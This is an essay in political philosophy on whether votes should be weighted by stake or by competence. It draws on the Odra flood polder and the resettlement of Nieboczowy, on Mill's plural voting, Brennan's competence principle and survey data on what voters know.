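# Stakes versus competence as grounds for unequal influence

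## Two reasons for giving some people more say

Modern democracies mostly give each person one vote. Philosophers and political scientists have offered two main reasons for giving some people more say than others. A decision may affect them more, or they may be better placed to judge it. These two reasons often favour different people.

The decision to build a flood reservoir in southwestern Poland was of this kind. In July 1997 the river Odra flooded, killing 54 people and causing about US$2.3 billion in damage, according to the World Bank's *Odra River Basin Flood Protection Project* (2021), the completion report on a scheme that the bank helped to finance. The Polish government decided to build a dry polder near the town of Racibórz. This basin would normally stand empty and would take in water when the river rose, lowering the peak downstream. Together with works around the city of Wrocław,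 it would protect more than 2.5 million people. It would also cover the site of two villages, Nieboczowy and Ligota Tworkowska, and about 700 people would have to leave.

Engineers and outside experts knew the most about the reservoir, but it was the villagers who had to make way for it. The engineers tested the design in hydraulic models against the flow of the 1997 flood, and an international panel of experts followed the construction. The villagers knew other things, chiefly what they would lose by leaving. Some of them formed a group called Citizens for the Defense of Nieboczowy to fight the plan. The World Bank's *In Poland, Instead of a Wrenching End* (2015) reports that most residents came to accept the plan after many meetings, and that the group renamed itself the Committee for the Establishment of the New Nieboczowy. About 200 people were to move together to a new site nine kilometres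 away. The others, worn down by the uncertainty, had sold their property and moved elsewhere. In September 2024 the finished reservoir held back a flood that the European Investment Bank describes as heavier than that of 1997. Both banks had a part in the project, so their accounts of how well it ended call for some caution.

If everyone on either side had voted on the plan, the villagers would have had about 0.03% of the votes. Each villager's vote would have had to count as about 3,600 ordinary votes for the villagers to match the people downstream. That weight may seem absurd, or it may seem a fair measure of the gap between losing a village and gaining some protection against a rare flood. The engineers would have had a negligible share of the votes.

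### Stake, competence and formal power

A person's *stake* in a decision is how much her interests differ between the options. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) hold that power should be proportional to stakes. They say that strong feeling alone does not entitle anyone to extra power, and they understand interests as human flourishing rather than money. A stake depends on what would happen under both options. Nieboczowy had flooded before and would probably have flooded again, which made staying worse and so reduced the villagers' stake in avoiding the move. Compensation also reduced it. The villagers could take a house of equal value and a plot in the new village, which covered the loss of a building but not the loss of neighbours who had gone elsewhere.

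The project's modellers estimated that a flood like the one in 1997 would occur once in 1,000 years, so the stake for city-dwellers downstream was a small yearly chance of a very large loss. According to the European Investment Bank, a flood at least as heavy came 27 years later, though one event cannot refute such an estimate. The size of the downstream stake still depended on a number that only specialists could supply, so anyone who wants to weight votes by stake will need their help.

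*Competence* is how likely a person is to judge a decision correctly by some stated standard, so who is most competent depends on the standard. Hydraulic engineers are more competent than farmers to judge whether the polder can absorb a flood of a given size. An elderly couple probably know best whether they would be better off in the new village or near their children in a city. The decision to build involved both sorts of question, and also the question of how much loss to a few people is justified by a benefit to many. There is no agreed standard for that last question, so it is hard to say who is competent to answer it.

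*Formal power* is influence that the rules fix, such as votes, vetoes or weights. The villagers had little of it, because the move fell under the World Bank's policy on "involuntary resettlement", meaning moves that residents have no right to refuse. The villagers still had influence. According to the World Bank, the public meetings that began in January 2002 strongly affected the design. People objected to a reservoir that would also generate electricity and supply water, and the planners settled on a dry one.

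This second kind of influence, won by giving reasons, works through other people's judgement. An engineer who persuades a thousand voters still has only one vote, and the people who now agree with her keep theirs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore see nothing wrong with experts having far more influence than others in discussion. They object to influence that bypasses reasons, which for them includes reputation as well as threats and bribes, so they would object if people followed an engineer only because of her title. They admit that they have no way to measure the difference in practice. The debate is over formal power, however, and few people on any side of it want to keep engineers from speaking.

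Whether someone has a say at all is a separate question from how large her say is, but the two are closely related, because leaving someone out amounts to giving her vote a weight of zero. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that in this sense every election so far has used unequal weights, usually equal ones for insiders and zero for everyone else. On the Odra, the choice of where to draw the voting boundary would have settled almost everything. The people who had to move would have decided a vote held only in the villages, but they would have been heavily outnumbered in a vote across the river basin. The river also flows through the Czech Republic and Germany, whose governments received a letter about the project and a chance to reply, which gave them some say but far less than a vote.

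### Why votes are usually equal

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) argues for treating people as equals in politics even though they differ in almost every ability. He means equality as a moral judgement, not a description. In his view, nobody's good is intrinsically worth more than anybody else's, so a government should give equal consideration to the interests of everyone its decisions bind. Dahl does not find this self-evident, and he defends it partly by considering the alternative. If a Citizen Jones proposed that the government always put Jones's interests first, nobody else would have a reason to agree. The same would be true if Jones spoke for a class or a caste, except for listeners who could count on belonging to the group in charge.

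That argument rules out giving people extra votes because they matter more. But Dahl acknowledges that political equality follows only with several further assumptions, so both grounds for unequal power can start from his premise. Someone who cares about stakes can say that a rule fails to consider everyone's interests equally if it lets people who are barely affected outvote people who will lose their homes. Someone who cares about competence can say that everyone's interests, counted equally, are best served when the people who understand the consequences have more votes. This was part of John Stuart Mill's reason for wanting to give extra votes to the educated.

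Each view can still accept equal votes as a special case. If votes should be proportional to stakes and all stakes are equal, all votes should be equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think stakes are roughly equal in national elections, which involve so many issues that citizens have comparable amounts to gain or lose.

One vote each can give the same result as stake-weighted voting even when stakes are only roughly equal. If the largest stake is at most one and a half times the smallest, a side with over 60% of the voters would win under either system. With 100 voters and a smallest stake of 1, that side's stakes would total more than 60, while the other side's would total less than 60 even if they all had the largest stake. If the largest stake is ten times the smallest, the majority needed to guarantee the same result rises to about 91%. Where the ratio runs into the thousands, as it might have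 on the Odra, one vote each can go against the weighted result even when the majority is overwhelming.

Considerations of competence can lead to equal influence in two ways. People may be about equally good at judging the matter, so nobody has a claim to extra votes on that ground. Or they may differ, but no one can measure the difference fairly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey discuss the ability to recognise and act on people's interests, and would let it count only where a public and defensible measure of it exists. Their example is age, which is a crude test of a child's judgement, but one that nearly everyone eventually passes and that carries no stigma for those who fail. They would treat all adults alike once they are above the age threshold.

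The case for equal votes is more provisional when it rests on competence than when it rests on stakes. It concedes that some people judge better and relies on the lack of a decent test for who they are, so a better test could upset it. Stakes are also hard to measure, and whoever assigned the weights, on either ground, would have a good opportunity to rig the result. One person, one vote takes little effort to apply and is easy to check, so its use in an election is not always evidence that voters have equal stakes or equal judgement.

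### From a say to a larger say

Even if votes are equal, we still have to decide who should have one. A popular answer is the all-affected principle: everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and nobody else should. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, cite a Roman precursor from the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Because of the word "similarly", the maxim covers only matters that affect everyone alike.

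The modern principle also doesn't specify how much say each affected person should get. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend votes in proportion to how much a decision affects each person, but they accept that the principle itself is compatible with many ways of weighting. On the Odra, it would allow one vote for each of the 2.5 million, votes in proportion to stake, or a scheme proposed by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everybody has the same total voting power and spreads it over the decisions that affect them. Under that scheme, a villager could use most of her voting power on the polder. All three schemes give the villagers a say, but they would have very different results.

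"More affected, more say" therefore needs a further premise. Angell and Huseby appeal to personal autonomy. They argue that people should direct their own lives, and that a person has less control over hers if people barely affected by a decision can outvote her on it. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, gives a different reason, that proportional influence fits best if democracy is a method of adding up interests. Someone who rejects both reasons can consistently accept the all-affected principle and equal votes.

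Existing practice supports the stronger claim less than it may seem to. Fung and Gray observe that a school's parent-teacher association is normally open to that school's parents and teachers, and they quote Dahl's remark that a similar tendency helps to explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities. But such arrangements mostly determine who takes part, and they do not give a bigger vote to the parent whose child is struggling. Shareholder meetings, where votes depend on the number of shares held, are a better example of graded power.

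In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl called the principle of affected interests very likely the best general rule of inclusion available. He then, as Fung and Gray recount, listed its awkward consequences, asking whether people who pay more tax should have more of a voice. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his own people should take part in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them.

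The same book lists competence as one of three criteria that can make a way of deciding legitimate. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982) describes all three. Under the criterion of personal choice, a process is valid to the extent that its decisions match what I would choose. Since others want the same, a rational egoist must give them equal weight. In politics, this criterion becomes the principle of affected interests, which gives anyone affected by a government's decisions a presumptive right to an equal part in them. The criterion of competence favours decisions informed by special knowledge, and the criterion of economy favours decisions that do not take up everybody's time.

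Dahl expected these to conflict and thought the best balance would vary from case to case. He did not regard deference to experts as undemocratic in itself. On Krouse's reading, democracy assumes that people are about equally competent to choose the basic ends of political life, which leaves room for expert authority over particular matters, though it is less clear how much. Dahl was prepared to accept a modest fall in productivity in exchange for letting workers govern their firms. Krouse objects that this trade makes sense only if taking part has some value of its own, beyond being a means to getting what one wants. If it does, other people's greater competence does not automatically outweigh that value.

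### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement is about rights and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The engineers may have known better than anyone in Nieboczowy whether the polder would work. Does that entitle them to more votes on whether the village should go, or only to a careful hearing? The stakes view faces a similar challenge, since a person with a great deal to lose might have a claim to protection or compensation rather than power.

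Other parts of the disagreement depend on evidence. Even if competence could justify extra votes, a state would have to identify the competent people, and those who pass its test may differ from everyone else in income, background or outlook. The definition of competence cannot settle whether the resulting decisions would be better.

The two grounds would seldom conflict if the people with the most at stake also judged best. They might, since someone about to lose a house has far more reason to study the plans than one voter among 2.5 million. But the threat of loss might instead make it harder to weigh the plans fairly. Nieboczowy could illustrate either possibility. Czesław Burek, the head of the local commune, told the World Bank that people there were used to floods and opposed moving even after the 1997 flood. Most of them later agreed to go, but by then they had learned more about the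 danger and secured a plan to move together, so they may have changed their minds because they judged better, because the offer was better, or both.

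## The case for giving more say to those with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power should be proportional to stakes, which they call the proportionality principle. It settles both who votes, which is everyone with a stake and no one else, and how much each vote counts. Under this principle, the whole Odra river basin would have voted, with the villagers' votes counting for much more, so nobody would have had to choose between a vote in the villages and a vote across the basin.

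Stakes depend on interests, so a voter who is furious about a statue she will never see has a strong preference but almost no stake. Other cases are harder to classify. In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, Angell (2024) imagines a group of friends choosing a film and then a takeaway. Annie has nightmares for days after a romantic comedy, and Donnie grew up in an Italian household and is fed up with Italian food. Angell's intuition is that Annie should have more say over the film and Donnie more over the food. Annie's nightmares plausibly harm her interests, but Donnie's boredom looks more like a strong preference. Miglino (2025) discusses the role of preference intensity in a published reply to Angell, *Preference Intensity, Age-Weighted Votes, and the Democratic Empowerment of Young Citizens*.

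Angell and Huseby would measure a person's stake in a decision by how many of her interests it touches, how important each one is to her, and how far the decision affects it. The second factor depends partly on her own view of her life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also allow for that view, since on many theories of justice a person's interests depend partly on what she thinks is best for her. Her feelings can therefore be evidence of a stake, though they don't create one.

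Some people with large stakes, such as young children and future generations, cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that trustees should represent these people's interests in proportion to their stakes. They think parents have no special insight into their children's long-term political interests, so on the main political issues they would spread the children's share of the vote over the whole electorate rather than give it to parents. But adding equally to every adult's vote changes no result, so in practice the children would depend on the goodwill of adult voters.

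### Respect and autonomy

The usual argument for equal votes is that people deserve equal respect, so their shared institutions should give equal consideration to their interests, and so they should have equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the first two steps, but think equal power follows only when stakes are roughly equal. If one person stands to lose her home and another stands to save five minutes on his commute, one vote each gives her interest far less consideration than his, relative to its size. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it is disrespectful to subject her to the will of people the decision barely affects.

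They add that a system can show everyone equal respect but little of it. If a country settled every village's affairs by national referendum, it would treat all villagers alike, but none of them would have much control over her own village. Local councils also treat villagers alike, but give each of them more control.

Some egalitarians, prominently Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, object that unequal votes damage relations between citizens, whatever the reason for the inequality. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people with different voting weights can still relate as moral, epistemic and social equals. This seems more convincing when the weights change from one decision to the next. A villager with a heavy vote on the polder would have a very light one on a tram line in Wrocław, so nobody could read her weight as a rank. A weight that a person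 kept for years would look more like a rank.

The argument from autonomy begins with decisions that concern only one person, such as what to believe or whom to marry, which that person should make alone. Suppose a second person gains a slight stake in one of these decisions. If everyone affected had an equal vote, the first person's share of the power would drop from all of it to half, but if power were proportional to stakes, it would drop only slightly. The political theorist Eva Erman, whom Angell quotes, similarly argues that equal votes draw an indefensible line between people a decision doesn't affect and people it hardly affects.

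In a large electorate, even a villager with 3,600 votes would rarely decide the result, but she would have a better chance of getting her way where it matters most to her. Angell and Huseby claim no more than this. They also deny that the aim is to maximise autonomy, because a state might then disenfranchise a few people to increase the autonomy of many. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer a further argument, based on results. They prove that, under certain assumptions, suitably weighted votes select the best available option.

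### Minorities, local government and rights

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their principle explains several institutions that people usually defend separately. One is the protection of minorities. Under simple majority rule, a majority with little at stake can impose a great loss on a minority. Judicial review, second chambers and vote trading between legislators all make this harder, and so would giving the minority heavier votes. Abstention sometimes protects a minority by accident. If 40% of voters care a great deal and all of them vote, they will win if more than a third of the other 60% stay at home.

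Local government is another of their examples. Towns decide most of their own affairs because town decisions mostly affect the people who live there. If democracy meant equal power for all, every important decision would go to a vote of the whole world. The same reasoning leads the two authors to favour some kind of world government for problems with worldwide consequences. But like the parent-teacher association, local government is weak evidence for weighted votes, because it mostly settles who votes rather than how much each vote counts.

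They treat individual rights as the limiting case, in which one person has the whole stake and therefore all the power. Others would violate proportionality by deciding where she must live or what she must think. When her conduct harms other people, they have a stake too, and her right gives way to some extent.

This last derivation does not work on its own. Suppose a man's choice of religion has a stake of 1,000 for him, and each of his neighbours has a stake of 1 because they dislike living near his temple. If everyone's stake counts, 1,001 neighbours can outvote him. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can reasonably answer that disliking a neighbour's religion is not the sort of interest that counts, but then their account of interests is what protects him. Another solution is a veto, which Angell suggests for very high stakes, such as a severe allergy to one of the foods on offer. A veto works however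 many people are on the other side. It fits a looser version of the principle, which gives people with more at stake more power, but not in exact proportion. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that this looser version is the one they care about.

### Three voters and three decisions

Angell and Huseby illustrate the case for weighting with three voters, A, B and C, who vote on three proposals, X, Y and Z. Each proposal matters immensely to one voter, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. They give no figures, but we can use 10 for each large stake and 1 for each small one.

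| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes (stake 10) | No (stake 1) | No (stake 1) |
| Voter B | No (stake 1) | Yes (stake 10) | No (stake 1) |
| Voter C | No (stake 1) | No (stake 1) | Yes (stake 10) |
| Equal votes | Fails, 1 to 2 | Fails, 1 to 2 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Proportional votes | Passes, 10 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 2 |

With equal votes, all three proposals fail, and each voter loses the decision that matters most to her. If all three passed instead, each voter would gain 10 on one proposal and lose 1 on each of the other two, leaving her 8 better off. Equal votes therefore produce results here that everyone likes less than the exact opposite. Brighouse and Fleurbaey discuss the same pattern as the "paradox of the referenda".

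The example depends on the size of the big stake. If it were 1.5 instead of 10, each proposal would lose by 1.5 votes to 2 under proportional voting too. That seems right, because each voter would give up 2 to gain 1.5. Under proportional voting, the person with the most at stake can still lose to many people with smaller stakes.

Three people around a table could also reach the better result with equal votes if they agreed to support one another's proposals. Such a bargain is much harder for millions of strangers, or when the decisions come years apart. Stakes are also seldom so evenly spread. Angell and Huseby accept that in many real cases some people will lose even on what matters most to them.

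### Three ways to set the weights

Under Angell and Huseby's rule, independent proportionality, a person's weight in a decision depends only on how much it affects her compared with everyone else. Under Goodin and Tanasoca's scheme, her weight also depends on her votes on other matters, because everyone has the same total voting weight to divide among decisions.

The two rules agree in the example of A, B and C. Each voter has a total stake of 12, so all three proposals pass if each voter divides her fixed total in proportion to her stakes. The rules differ when one person has more at stake overall. Suppose Ann has a stake of 10 in each of five decisions, and Ben has a stake of 10 in only one of them. Independent proportionality gives them equal weight on the decision they share. Under an equal total, Ann uses only a fifth of her power on that decision and Ben uses all of his, so his vote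 counts five times as much as hers.

Goodin and Tanasoca accept this sort of result because they take democratic equality to require that everyone's votes be equally consequential. Angell and Huseby think this requirement gets the point of voting wrong. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and both fall in love with someone in Australia, which gives both an interest in Australian border rules. France is more powerful than Sweden, so Albert already has more power over the world. To equalise their total power, his vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's, even though the rules affect them in the same way. Angell and Huseby call this resource fetishism, meaning equality in voting power for its own sake, whatever it does for people's lives. They admit that the illustration is speculative, since Goodin and Tanasoca don't explain how to measure a state's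 power.

The fixed total does have practical advantages. Someone who must divide a limited supply of votes cannot gain by claiming that everything matters enormously to her, and officials would need to know much less about her life. Angell and Huseby grant that the fixed total might appeal as a compromise for such reasons, but Goodin and Tanasoca present it as the ideal.

Under the third rule, from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a gain or loss of a given size carries more weight for people who are worse off. A person's weight in a choice between options x and y is |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where I measures how well her interests fare and f is a function that rises more and more slowly. Suppose f is the square root and a decision raises both a poor person and a rich person by 21, the first from 4 to 25 and the second from 100 to 121. The poor person gets a weight of 5 − 2 = 3, and the rich person gets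 11 − 10 = 1.

Angell and Huseby object that this rule could give a larger stake to someone whom the decision barely affects, merely because he is slightly worse off than justice requires. They also say that two equally well-off people would have equal stakes even if the decision affected one hugely and the other hardly at all. The formula does not support the second objection, since a small change in a person's interests gives a small weight. Whether the first objection holds depends on f. If the poor person moves only from 4 to 4.41, the square root gives him a weight of 0.1, a tenth of the rich person's. With a function that favours the worse off more steeply, such as f(I) = −1/I, he would have about 13 times the rich person's weight. The first objection therefore applies to extreme versions of the rule, but not to all of them.

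They also doubt that the rule would reliably promote justice. A poor man with a heavily weighted vote may support a candidate whose policies make him poorer, which would give him an even heavier vote at the next election. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that people can be wrong about a policy's consequences, and hope that well-designed public deliberation will help. The stakes view has to rely on voters' judgement here, and their mistakes are a worse problem for a rule meant to produce just results than for one that claims only to respect autonomy.

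### Would the rich get more votes?

Wealthy people own more, so more decisions affect what they own, and giving more say to those with more at stake could therefore favor them. A woman with factories in ten towns has a stake in ten planning disputes, while her employees may have a stake in one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that older voting systems excluded people without property partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in politics.

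Angell and Huseby reply that money is a poor measure of interests. If equal percentage losses matter equally, a billionaire who loses 10 million has lost 1% of her fortune and has a tenth of the stake of someone who loses 5,000 out of 50,000. There are also usually many other people with interests that don't come from property, such as clean air or cheap housing. Angell and Huseby add that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it, so the stake of a small group about to lose a site central to its way of life may outweigh the billionaire's. This brings them closer to the rule they reject, since they too now favour the worse off. They insist, however, that a principle for distributing autonomy is not a theory of distributive justice.

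Later work suggests that the poor often have more at stake. Angell observes that when a government cuts spending on schools or health care, the rich can buy what they need and the poor cannot. Guerrero makes the same point in *Power Inversion Democracy*, and argues that equal consideration does not require treating an interest in a $500 bottle of wine as equal to an interest in lead-free drinking water. His main argument, however, is that the rich already influence politics through money, status and control of information, so their votes should count for less to compensate. His simplest scheme divides an electorate of 100 million into 100 equal groups by power. Each member of the most powerful group gets one vote and each member of the least powerful gets 100, so the bottom million have about as many votes as the top 14 million.

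The remaining objection concerns total influence. Angell and Huseby admit that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people, both in particular decisions and overall, because they have more interests. They find this no worse than extra influence for anyone else with many interests. A reader who disagrees has a reason to prefer the fixed total, which rules out greater overall influence. Either way, the reply works only if those who assign the weights can avoid measuring stakes in money, which is usually the easiest thing to measure.

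### Measuring stakes

If people could report their own stakes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Another objection is that officials who could measure stakes exactly could calculate the best decision without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the size of a stake is separate from its direction. Officials may know that a new road matters far more to the people beside it than to anyone else, but they would still need a vote to learn whether those people want it.

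Rough knowledge of voters' stakes may be enough to improve on equal votes. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) study how much less welfare a winning candidate can produce than the best one because the voting rule has limited information about how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Without further assumptions, this shortfall has no limit. They argue that it is reasonable to assume some knowledge of stakes, and show that reweighting votes accordingly limits the shortfall.

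A voting weight is harder to inflate if officials can check it without asking the voter, and Angell proposes basing it on age. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens of a modern state have roughly equal stakes in its laws because their interests are so interconnected. Angell agrees that their interests are interconnected but denies that this makes their stakes equal, since some voters will live with the results for much longer than others. Laws are hard to reverse, and each parliament limits what later ones can do. On this view, the weight of a person's vote should fall gradually with age, and people should be able to vote from about 15. Angell's opinion piece *When Should A Young Person’s Vote Count For More?* gives the example of Gus Sharpe, a 19-year-old who wanted Britain to stay in the European Union and felt after the 2016 referendum that his generation had the most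 at stake.

Angell also argues that age weights are largely compatible with giving everyone equal power over a lifetime. Suppose Bart and Art are the same age, but Bart will live through four elections and Art through five, and each has 100 votes to use over his lifetime. Bart could cast 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes in successive elections, and Art about 33, 27, 20, 13 and 7. If each had one vote per election instead, Art would have a quarter more power over his lifetime than Bart. But age weights don't fully track stakes here, because in the first election Art has more at stake, with a longer future ahead of him, yet has fewer votes.

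Age will also be a poor guide to some individuals' stakes. An 80-year-old who relies on a public care home may have more at stake in the next budget than a 20-year-old about to emigrate. Angell claims only a presumption in favour of age weights, and leaves aside the practical problems of introducing them. More detailed measures would be more accurate but more intrusive. Guerrero faces the same choice in measuring power, which could be done with a few broad bands of income and education or with detailed records of each person's assets, debts and social media following.

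Two recent proposals avoid some of this difficulty. *Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca 2025) explores the idea that citizens could do the weighting themselves, by considering everyone's claims in proportion to how much the decision affects them and then casting an ordinary vote. No official would need to measure anything, but the villagers on the Odra would have depended on the fairness of 2.5 million people downstream, and might well have preferred votes that counted for more. *Having enough of a say* (Bengtson and Nielsen 2025) sets out a view on which everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not it equals anyone else's. That would require less precision, although how much is enough may depend on what a person has at stake.

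These difficulties are probably a good reason to keep equal votes in many elections, but they would make equal votes a practical compromise rather than a requirement of principle. Bengtson reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline*, arguing that the reasons behind the most prominent views of who should have a vote cannot robustly justify giving each person exactly one.

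### Stakes in an unjust outcome

A slaveholder has a lot to lose from abolition. If voting weights depended only on how much each person stood to gain or lose, he would have a heavy vote on whether to keep his slaves. The enslaved people would have heavier votes, but it seems wrong for his potential loss to give his vote any extra weight.

Angell and Huseby deal with such cases by assuming, without argument, a moral filter that removes offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Angell also mentions, in a related context, that stakes could be measured from the outcome to which people are morally entitled. On that measure, the slaveholder loses nothing that was rightly his. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie the definition of stakes to a theory of justice, arguing that any measure independent of justice would sometimes work against it. None of these answers requires taking the vote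 away from wrongdoers altogether. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that most bans on voting by prisoners are unjustified, because prisoners still have legitimate stakes in the laws they will live under after release.

All of these answers require a moral judgement before anyone votes. Angell and Huseby object to the priority rule on these grounds, because citizens disagree about what justice requires, and basing weights on one theory of justice would settle that question for them. Their own filter also settles a moral question in advance, though a smaller one. It is easier to defend, because far more people agree that a wish to harm others should count for nothing than agree on how much priority the worse off should have. But many disputes involve less agreement than there is about slavery. When a city votes on rent control, landlords and tenants disagree about whether the landlords' expected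 income is a legitimate interest or an unfair advantage, and the weight of the landlords' votes would depend on who was right.

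## The case for giving more say to those who judge better

Having a stake in a decision might entitle someone to a vote, but not to an equal one. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill wrote that everyone with a direct interest in a matter has a claim to a voice in it, but he called the idea that everyone should have an equal voice "a totally different proposition." If two people share an interest in some business and disagree about it, one has to give way, and Mill thought it worse for the wiser person to give way to the more ignorant one than the reverse.

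Mill used stakes mostly to decide who votes, and competence to decide how much each vote counts. He made an exception for matters that concern only one person, who may follow her own opinion no matter how much wiser someone else is. National affairs concern everyone, but nobody has to give up her opinion entirely, because every opinion can be counted, with some given more weight.

### Mill's plural voting

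Mill called it a "personal injustice" to deny a vote to someone who has the same interest in public affairs as other people. He would still have denied one to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, and to people who paid no tax or had recently received poor relief. The literacy rule is a minimal test of competence. The tax rule is closer to a test of stake, since Mill feared that people who paid nothing would be lavish with other people's money. He would have liked to require some history and geography too, but thought no one could yet test for them without favouritism and fraud.

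Above this minimum, the more competent would get extra votes. Mill admitted that we cannot tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought we could compare large groups fairly accurately. Until there was a trustworthy system of examinations, he would have relied on occupation. He argued that a foreman is generally more intelligent than an ordinary labourer, and a banker more than a tradesman, so anyone who had done the higher job successfully for about three years might have two or more votes. Members of the professions and university graduates would also qualify. Anyone else, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. Mill rejected wealth as a ground for extra votes because he thought getting rich depends much more on accident than on merit.

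He also insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else combined. Otherwise the educated might pass laws that favour their own class, just as he feared manual labourers would if all votes were equal. If the privileged voters have two votes each, for example, they must make up less than a third of the electorate. If they make up a tenth of it, they can have up to eight votes each.

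If the purpose of voting is good government, Mill needs a reason to give even one vote to someone whose judgement is worthless. In *What justifies electoral voice?*, Turner answers on Mill's behalf that a vote has two functions. It lets a person inform the government of their interests and point of view, which requires no special competence, and it helps to steer policy, which does. The first function justifies giving everyone a vote, and the second justifies giving some people extra votes. Turner adds that Mill later conceded that plural voting might be unnecessary in a country where everyone had an adequate education.

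The first function depends on politicians having a reason to listen. Malcolm, in *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, develops Mill's argument that rulers must consider the people who can vote them out but might neglect everyone else. He thinks this incentive would largely survive if 5% of citizens had a second vote, but would be much weaker if half of them did. People with one vote would then be half the electorate but have only a third of the votes. That arrangement would also exceed Mill's limit.

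### Brennan's competence principle

The philosopher Jason Brennan would go further than Mill and take the vote away from people who cannot use it competently. His argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) begins with three juries. One ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant. Another convicts because of bizarre conspiracy theories. The third, made up of Christians, convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan holds that a defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, and that a government should not enforce them if it knows how the juries reached them.

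This is so even if the verdict happens to be correct and the same jury judged all its other cases well, because the jury negligently exposed the defendant to a serious risk and he could not walk away. Brennan compares the jury to a doctor who chooses a drug by having a witchdoctor read letters in alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

Brennan derives the competence principle from such cases, which holds that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or significantly change their prospects, as the result of an incompetent decision. A decision can count as incompetent because the people who made it were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or because generally competent people made it badly.

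He then extends the principle from juries to governments. Police officers, judges and ministers also make momentous decisions for people who must comply. Voters choose who holds this power, so the principle covers them too. If most of them choose at random, or out of wishful thinking or racism, they impose a ruler on better-informed voters, and on children and foreign residents who have no vote.

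The last step, from the electorate to each voter, is the weakest. A group could judge competently even if many of its members did not. Brennan replies that we would reject a jury's verdict on a black defendant if we learned that some of the jurors were rabid racists, even if the others were reasonable. He adds that voters have little reason to study the issues because one vote almost never changes the result. In his view, a state may therefore have to screen individuals to get a competent electorate.

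The principle applies only when a lot is at stake, so it would not cover a vote on the colours of a flag. Stakes therefore matter as much to Brennan as to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, but he thinks they entitle people to a competent decision rather than to more power over it. A defendant has more at stake in his trial than anyone else, which gives him a right to competent jurors but no vote on the verdict. The villagers of Nieboczowy would likewise have had a right to a competent decision about the polder, but their losses would not have entitled them to 3,600 votes each, or even to one vote if they failed the test of competence.

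The comparison with a trial is less convincing here. Courts keep defendants off juries because the main question is what happened, and a defendant's wish to go free is no evidence about that. But whoever decided about the polder had to weigh the villagers' losses. An advantage of Brennan's argument is its modesty, since he disqualifies bad judges without claiming that the best ones have a right to rule. However, his argument applies to real elections only if many voters are incompetent.

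### How much voters know

Many Americans lack basic knowledge of their political system. In an August 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,034 U.S. adults, 65% could name all three branches of government, the same share as in 2024 (Rozansky 2026, *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*). When asked which rights the First Amendment protects, 9% named all five and 24% named none.

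More people know who is in power. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), 71% correctly named the party that controlled the Senate and 73% the party that controlled the House of Representatives. In December 2023, only 52% and 59% did. The question was probably easier in 2026 because Republicans held both chambers, whereas in 2023 each party held one. These figures may also overstate what voters know. In 2023, 34% named the wrong party for the Senate. If they were all guessing, about as many others guessed correctly, and only about 18% actually knew.

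People who take part in politics tend to know more about it. Morris's *The less voters knew, the more they liked Trump in 2024* reports that about 75% of people who voted in 2024 could say who controlled both chambers of Congress. Pew Research Center's *Less engaged groups are more likely to answer 'not sure'* reports a September 2025 survey in which 84% of a group called "Mobilizers" knew who controlled the Senate.

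It is less clear how well these quizzes measure competence. Mulligan defends giving competent people more votes, but in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* (2018) he doubts that knowing how a bill becomes law makes anyone a better judge of policy. Evidence about how people vote is more relevant. Malcolm describes work by the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who argue that voters punish governments for things beyond their control, including natural disasters and shark attacks. They also find that voters judge a government's economic record mainly on the last few months before an election.

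Malcolm replies that voters can still judge the things that matter most to them. When the river Elbe flooded in 2002, the German government sent 45,000 soldiers and spent heavily on relief. The governing Social Democrats gained about 7 percentage points in the affected regions at the election a month later, and about a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election, in 2005. This is good evidence that voters notice when a government helps them. It does not show whether they would have rewarded a government for preventing the flood by building a polder, which would have been much harder to notice.

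### Can an ignorant crowd judge well?

A large group can make good decisions even if most of its members know very little, an effect known as the miracle of aggregation. Suppose a million people choose between two candidates, and 98% of them in effect toss a coin. The other 20,000 are informed, and all vote for the better candidate. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, with a typical deviation of about 500 votes from half, so the informed voters decide the election.

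In a related argument, the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority of a group can be much more reliable than its members. Mulligan calculates that if each person is right with probability 0.6 and they judge independently, the majority in a group of 11 is right with probability 0.75, in a group of 23 with probability 0.84, and in a group of 101 with probability 0.98. On these assumptions, a national electorate would almost never be wrong.

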